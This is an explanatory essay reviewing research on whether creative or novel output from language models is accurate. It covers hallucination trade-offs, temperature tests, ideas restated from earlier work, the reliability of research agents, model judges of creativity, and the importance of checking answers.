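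However, dull text is not always accurate. Training text contains many widespread mistakes, which is why choosing a model's most common answer lowered its accuracy on a test of popular misconceptions. The findings on creativity affect trust mainly when a text must be both new and true, as with a scientific hypothesis, or when a reader takes one quality as a sign of the other.

### The price of unusual words

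Researchers call a plausible falsehood with no clear source a hallucination. A common argument is that a model has to choose unlikely words to write anything new, and that unlikely words are more often wrong. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, write this trade-off as

accuracy + α × creativity = κ

where κ is the model's total capacity and α is the weight of creativity relative to accuracy. With invented values of 1 for κ and 0.5 for α, a model with a creativity of 0.4 has an accuracy of 0.8. Raising its creativity to 0.6 lowers its accuracy to 0.7.

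Mohsin and colleagues assume this equation without deriving it. If κ is fixed, the two qualities cannot both rise, so the conclusion is built into the equation, as it was with Cropley's ceiling. Even if the equation held for one model, a better model could have a larger κ and improve on both qualities.

Their distinction between two kinds of uncertainty is more useful. If a user asks where an obscure person was born, the model may not have learned the fact, and trying unlikely words will produce a made-up answer. If a user asks for the opening of a fairy tale, many continuations are good, and an unlikely one isn't a factual error. Raising the temperature setting makes the model choose unlikely words more often in both cases.

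Kalavasis and colleagues prove a narrower result about models that learn only from correct examples. They show that, for most collections of possible languages, a large class of these models, including next-token predictors, cannot eventually produce every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

Suppose a program sees numbers from a hidden set, which contains either every whole number, positive and negative, or every whole number from some lowest one upward. The lowest number it has seen is −40. If it never goes below −40, it will always be right, but it will miss part of the set if there is no lowest number. If it tries −41, it may be wrong. Correct examples alone can never prove that the set has a lowest number, but a single number marked as incorrect would. Kalavasis and colleagues show that incorrect examples make it possible to avoid errors and still cover the whole set, and suggest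 that feedback during alignment training could supply them.

The theorem requires complete coverage, which no user needs, and it gives no error rate. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026), which uses a similar framework, concludes that a program can be broad if it hallucinates sometimes, and that it can make these hallucinations rare but cannot eliminate them.

In tests of real models, moderate changes in temperature usually make little difference to accuracy. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares temperatures from 0 to 1 for 90 combinations of model, text length and hardware. A temperature of 0 was the most accurate in 54 of them, and a higher temperature was in the other 36. With texts of about 32,000 tokens, a model's best and worst temperatures typically differed by about 2 percentage points, but the gap reached 8.8 points for one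 small model. The choice of model mattered far more, with a difference of more than 70 points between the best and worst models.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a test of little-known facts, gives similar results. Four models answered 1,094 questions at temperatures of 0 and 1, and each model's share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point. Qwen3.6 gave complete answers to only about 16 percent of the questions at either setting, so missing knowledge probably caused most of its failures. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), most models also barely changed, but Falcon-7B, a weaker model, was an exception. The similarity between its answers and the reference answers fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one set of questions.

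These tests used temperatures of 1 or lower, and much higher settings produce nonsense. At or below 1, temperature may affect accuracy as little as it affects variety because alignment training has already narrowed the model's choice of words.

In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) applied three methods of reducing hallucination to open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, expecting all three to reduce creativity. They measured creativity in programming by how many of the techniques in a solution were missing from about 30 human solutions, and in stories by how rarely word sequences repeated.

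| Method | How it works | Change in the creativity measure |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of verification | The model drafts an answer, writes and answers questions that test it, then revises | Mostly up, by as much as 12.5% |
| Contrasting layers | The software subtracts an early layer's guess at the next token from a later layer's | Mostly down, by as much as 8% |
| Retrieval (programming only) | The software finds related documents and adds them to the prompt | Between −5% and +3% |

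A general trade-off would have moved all three in the same direction. Banerjee and colleagues found that the early layers, which the second method subtracts, were most closely linked to creative answers. Strengthening the layers linked to creativity and weakening the others raised the creativity measure without reducing correctness. The changes are small, though, and nonsense would also score well on the story measure. Neither task tests factual knowledge.

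Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an article based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes a similar tension in agents that propose hypotheses. Agents tuned for caution tend toward familiar ideas, and agents tuned for originality make more mistakes. These observations come from the developers' experience, not from measurements. The evidence that novelty reduces accuracy is therefore strong for extreme settings but fairly weak for ordinary ones.

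### Old ideas in new words

Some ideas that seem new are accurate but already exist. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled 50 research documents written by models. Earlier studies had only asked reviewers how novel an idea seemed.

The experts found that 12 of the 50 documents (24 percent) paraphrased the method of an existing paper or borrowed heavily from earlier work, and the original researchers confirmed these cases. Including unconfirmed cases raises the figure to 36 percent. In the published version, Gupta and Pruthi report that another 32 percent of the ideas partly overlapped with earlier research. Plagiarism software failed to catch the copying.

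A reviewer of the paper objected that it had no control group. Pruthi and Gupta (2025) told the conference's chairs that they had responded by analyzing human-written papers as well. The team behind AI Scientist, Sakana's automated research system, argued that many of the overlaps were missing citations of a kind common among human authors. Both objections are reasonable, because researchers also restate old work without knowing it, and the 24 percent figure does not show how much worse the models are than humans. But anyone about to spend months on a model's idea should still search the literature first.

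Early research agents were bad at checking whether ideas were new. Beel (2025) found that AI Scientist relied on simple keyword searches and classed several established ideas as novel, including micro-batching, a standard way of training a model on small groups of examples. Northwestern University's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) introduces a commentary in which scientists there and at the US National Institutes of Health say researchers are responsible for proper attribution when they use these tools.

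A copied method may work perfectly well, since someone has often tested it already. The falsehood is in the claim that it is new.

### Findings and interpretations

Kosmos is an AI research system from Edison Scientific. A scientist gives it a data set and a broad aim, and its agents spend up to 12 hours analyzing the data, reading papers and proposing hypotheses. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to check 102 statements from three of its reports without seeing the code or papers behind them. The counts in the table were calculated from the paper's percentages.

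| Kind of statement | Upheld | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Synthesis statements interpret the data in light of the literature, so they are often where a report makes a new claim. Mitchener and colleagues sorted the statements by source rather than originality, so their test does not directly measure whether errors rise with originality, though that is plausible.

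The sample also includes only 19 synthesis statements, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 77 percent. The gap between the synthesis statements and the others is wider than chance would usually produce, but all the statements come from three reports that the system's developers chose as representative. Nobody made the same check on human scientists' interpretations, which may also fail more often than their data analyses.

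One of the paper's examples shows how an interpretation can go too far. Kosmos received measurements of brain chemistry from mice whose brains had cooled. It concluded, as an unpublished human analysis had, that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Nine of its top 15 chemicals matched the human list. Kosmos then ruled out that the brains were also making new building blocks from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the data could not settle this question, because the measurements recorded only the amount of each chemical at one moment, not how fast the brain was making it.

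The risk of error also grows when a conclusion depends on several statements. If it depends on one statement of each kind in the table, and the errors are independent, all three will be right only about 41 percent of the time (0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579). Kosmos links every statement to code or a paper, which makes a wrong figure or a misread source easier to find. The links help less with a synthesis, because its conclusion can be wrong even when every source is right.

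### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that can answer an easy question do so consistently. Its 544 questions come in families of four close variants. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front are not steaming.

The five best of 18 models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when a family of variants counted only if the model was consistently right across the variants and repeated tries. All five scored 100 percent when one success was enough. Across the 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

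Small error rates matter a lot to anyone who asks many questions. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 89 percent of the time and sixteen in a row right 61 percent of the time.

The exam probably exaggerates how often models fail at simple tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so people who use models only for text have less to worry about. The exam also does not test creativity. Its plan included a category for analogies, but the final set has no analogy questions.

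The findings matter for how people read reports of creative success. A score based on the best of many attempts shows the most a model can do, but someone who asks once gets a typical answer. Training a model to be more consistent can also reduce variety, as it did in the Olmo models' stories.

### Models as judges of creativity

Because models produce far more text than people can read, many systems use a model as a judge to choose the best. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared such a judge with human readers on 100 short stories by people and 100 by five models. Neither the judge nor the readers knew who or what had written each story. The table shows their scores out of 5 for three of the 11 qualities they rated.

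| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Model judge, human stories | Model judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

The differences between the readers' scores in the table are too small to be statistically significant. The judge favored the AI stories on all 11 qualities and gave every one of them full marks for creativity, so its scores could not help anyone choose among them. On the human stories, its rankings correlated with the readers' at only 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. It did best on elaboration, at 0.31, probably because detail is easier to recognize. A formula called the Creativity Index did no better, correlating at 0.07 with the readers' creativity scores.

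Readers disagree about fiction, as the lay judges in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's contest did, which limits how well any judge can match them. That could partly explain the low correlations, but not why the model gave every AI story full marks. The test used only one model as a judge, so another might do better.

Model judges have similar trouble with scientific ideas. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 26 models propose hypotheses from the research problems in recent papers, then asked the papers' authors to rate the hypotheses. They received 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists. No model judge's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality, even when the judge could search the web. The judges rated most ideas slightly above the middle of the scale.

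Bao and colleagues improved the judgement of a 14-billion-parameter model by training it on the scientists' ratings. Given pairs of ideas it had not seen, the model picked the one that the scientist had found more novel 69 percent of the time in biology and 64 percent of the time in social science. In a separate collection of conference reviews, two human reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but poor judgement does not seem to be permanent in these models.

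A judge trained this way also learns the scientists' biases. The scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, although they rated those ideas as less novel. They also cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new. A company that used such a judge to filter ideas would probably get sound proposals but lose some of the unusual ones.

### Fewer null results in 39 million papers

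Weak originality can also make a whole body of research misleading, even if each paper in it is accurate. Science depends on null claims, which state that one thing has no effect on another or that the two are unrelated. Bao and colleagues found that all 26 models they tested proposed null hypotheses less often than scientists did. They suggest that models see few examples of null claims in training because journals publish few null results.

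They then used a program to search for null claims in the abstracts of 38,863,847 papers in medicine and the social sciences from 2010 to 2025. On average, 74 percent of the medical abstracts and 77 percent of the social science abstracts contained none. This share had been falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, then rose sharply in both fields, and more in medicine, where more papers use or study AI.

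Bao and colleagues measured the range of ideas by representing each paper as a point, with papers on similar subjects close together, and calculating the average distance from the center of the field. In medicine, the range grew at first after language models arrived, then shrank. They report no such narrowing in the social sciences.

Bao and colleagues describe language models as the cause of the decline in null claims, but their evidence is a change over time in two fields. Other things changed after 2022, and two fields are too few to establish that more AI use leads to fewer null claims. The program read only abstracts, so some authors may have let a chatbot drop a null result from the abstract while still reporting it in the paper. The models' behavior in the survey makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

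Missing null results can make a useless drug appear to work. Suppose five studies of such a drug measure effects of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, which average zero. If only the last two are published, the average becomes 1.5. Neither published study is dishonest, but a model that summarizes both accurately will still give the wrong impression.

Shared tools can add a second distortion. Bao and colleagues simulated a field in which each study's result is the true effect, plus a bias that all the studies share, plus random error. Running more studies averages out the random error but not the shared bias. In the simulation, AI was most useful in young fields with few studies and did the most harm in mature ones. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions and do not estimate the harm in any real field.

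### What a check is worth

Another invented example shows how much depends on checking. Suppose that 2 percent of a model's attempts at a hard problem are right. In 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one right answer is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87 percent

On average, two of the answers will be right and 98 wrong. Someone who cannot tell them apart and picks one at random still has a 2 percent chance of being right. The 87 percent chance of getting at least one right answer helps only a person who can check the answers reliably. In the table, the check accepts nine out of ten right answers, and the share of wrong answers it accepts varies.

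| Wrong answers that pass the check | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 9.8 | 16% |
| 1% | 1.8 | 0.98 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 1.8 | 0.098 | 95% |

When only 2 percent of answers are right, a check that lets through one wrong answer in ten still accepts mostly wrong answers. Reading is often a much weaker check. In the society of 936 AI agents, reviewers who only read the text missed the flaw in 5 of 16 faulty drafts and objected to 10 of the 16 corrected ones. At those rates, reading would raise the chance that an accepted answer is right only from 2 to about 2.4 percent. Asking the model to choose among its own answers brings back the problem of verification failure.

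The 87 percent figure also holds only if the attempts differ. If the 100 answers repeat only ten ideas, each with a 2 percent chance, the figure falls to 18 percent.

The time and effort needed to check generated content vary greatly. A computer can check a proof written in Lean without anyone reading it, while a biologist may have to wait for cells to grow. According to Google DeepMind's article, ideas are now abundant and easy to produce, but testing is still slow and expensive in most sciences.

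### Uses that the evidence supports

Relying on a model's original work is most justified in fields where answers can be checked easily and almost perfectly, such as formal mathematics and some kinds of programming. People can then trust an answer because it passed the check, so it matters little how the model found it or how often it failed. Programming tests are less complete than proof checkers, since a program can pass all its tests and still contain a mistake.

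Experts also have good reason to use models to suggest hypotheses that they will then test. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, compare this to finding a wet lawn in the morning. Either rain or a sprinkler would explain it, so somebody has to look for further evidence. They argue that a model can supply the possible explanations but cannot verify them without help from other systems. Models now often have that help, because agents can run code and experiments, but the case of the mouse brains shows that running an analysis is not enough if the data cannot answer the question.

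Google DeepMind's article describes a success of this kind. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. He chose two from his own reading, and Co-Scientist, the company's hypothesis agent, chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are far too few to compare a model with an expert, and the company selected the example. Still, the risk was low, because a wrong suggestion led only to a failed laboratory test and never reached a patient.

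In ordinary factual writing, a lack of originality matters little. The main risk is that the model does not know the subject, so it makes sense to compare models on similar questions and to check claims about obscure matters most carefully. Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for either. In fiction and advertising, false statements about imaginary things do no harm, and the main risk is that other people will get much the same text. Human readers should choose among drafts, since a model judge may give them all the top score.

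The evidence does not support accepting a model's claim that an idea is new, or treating its interpretation of several studies as a finding before someone has tested it. It also does not support treating the creativity scores a model gives as measurements, unless someone has first compared that model's scores with the judgements of suitable people on the same kind of work.
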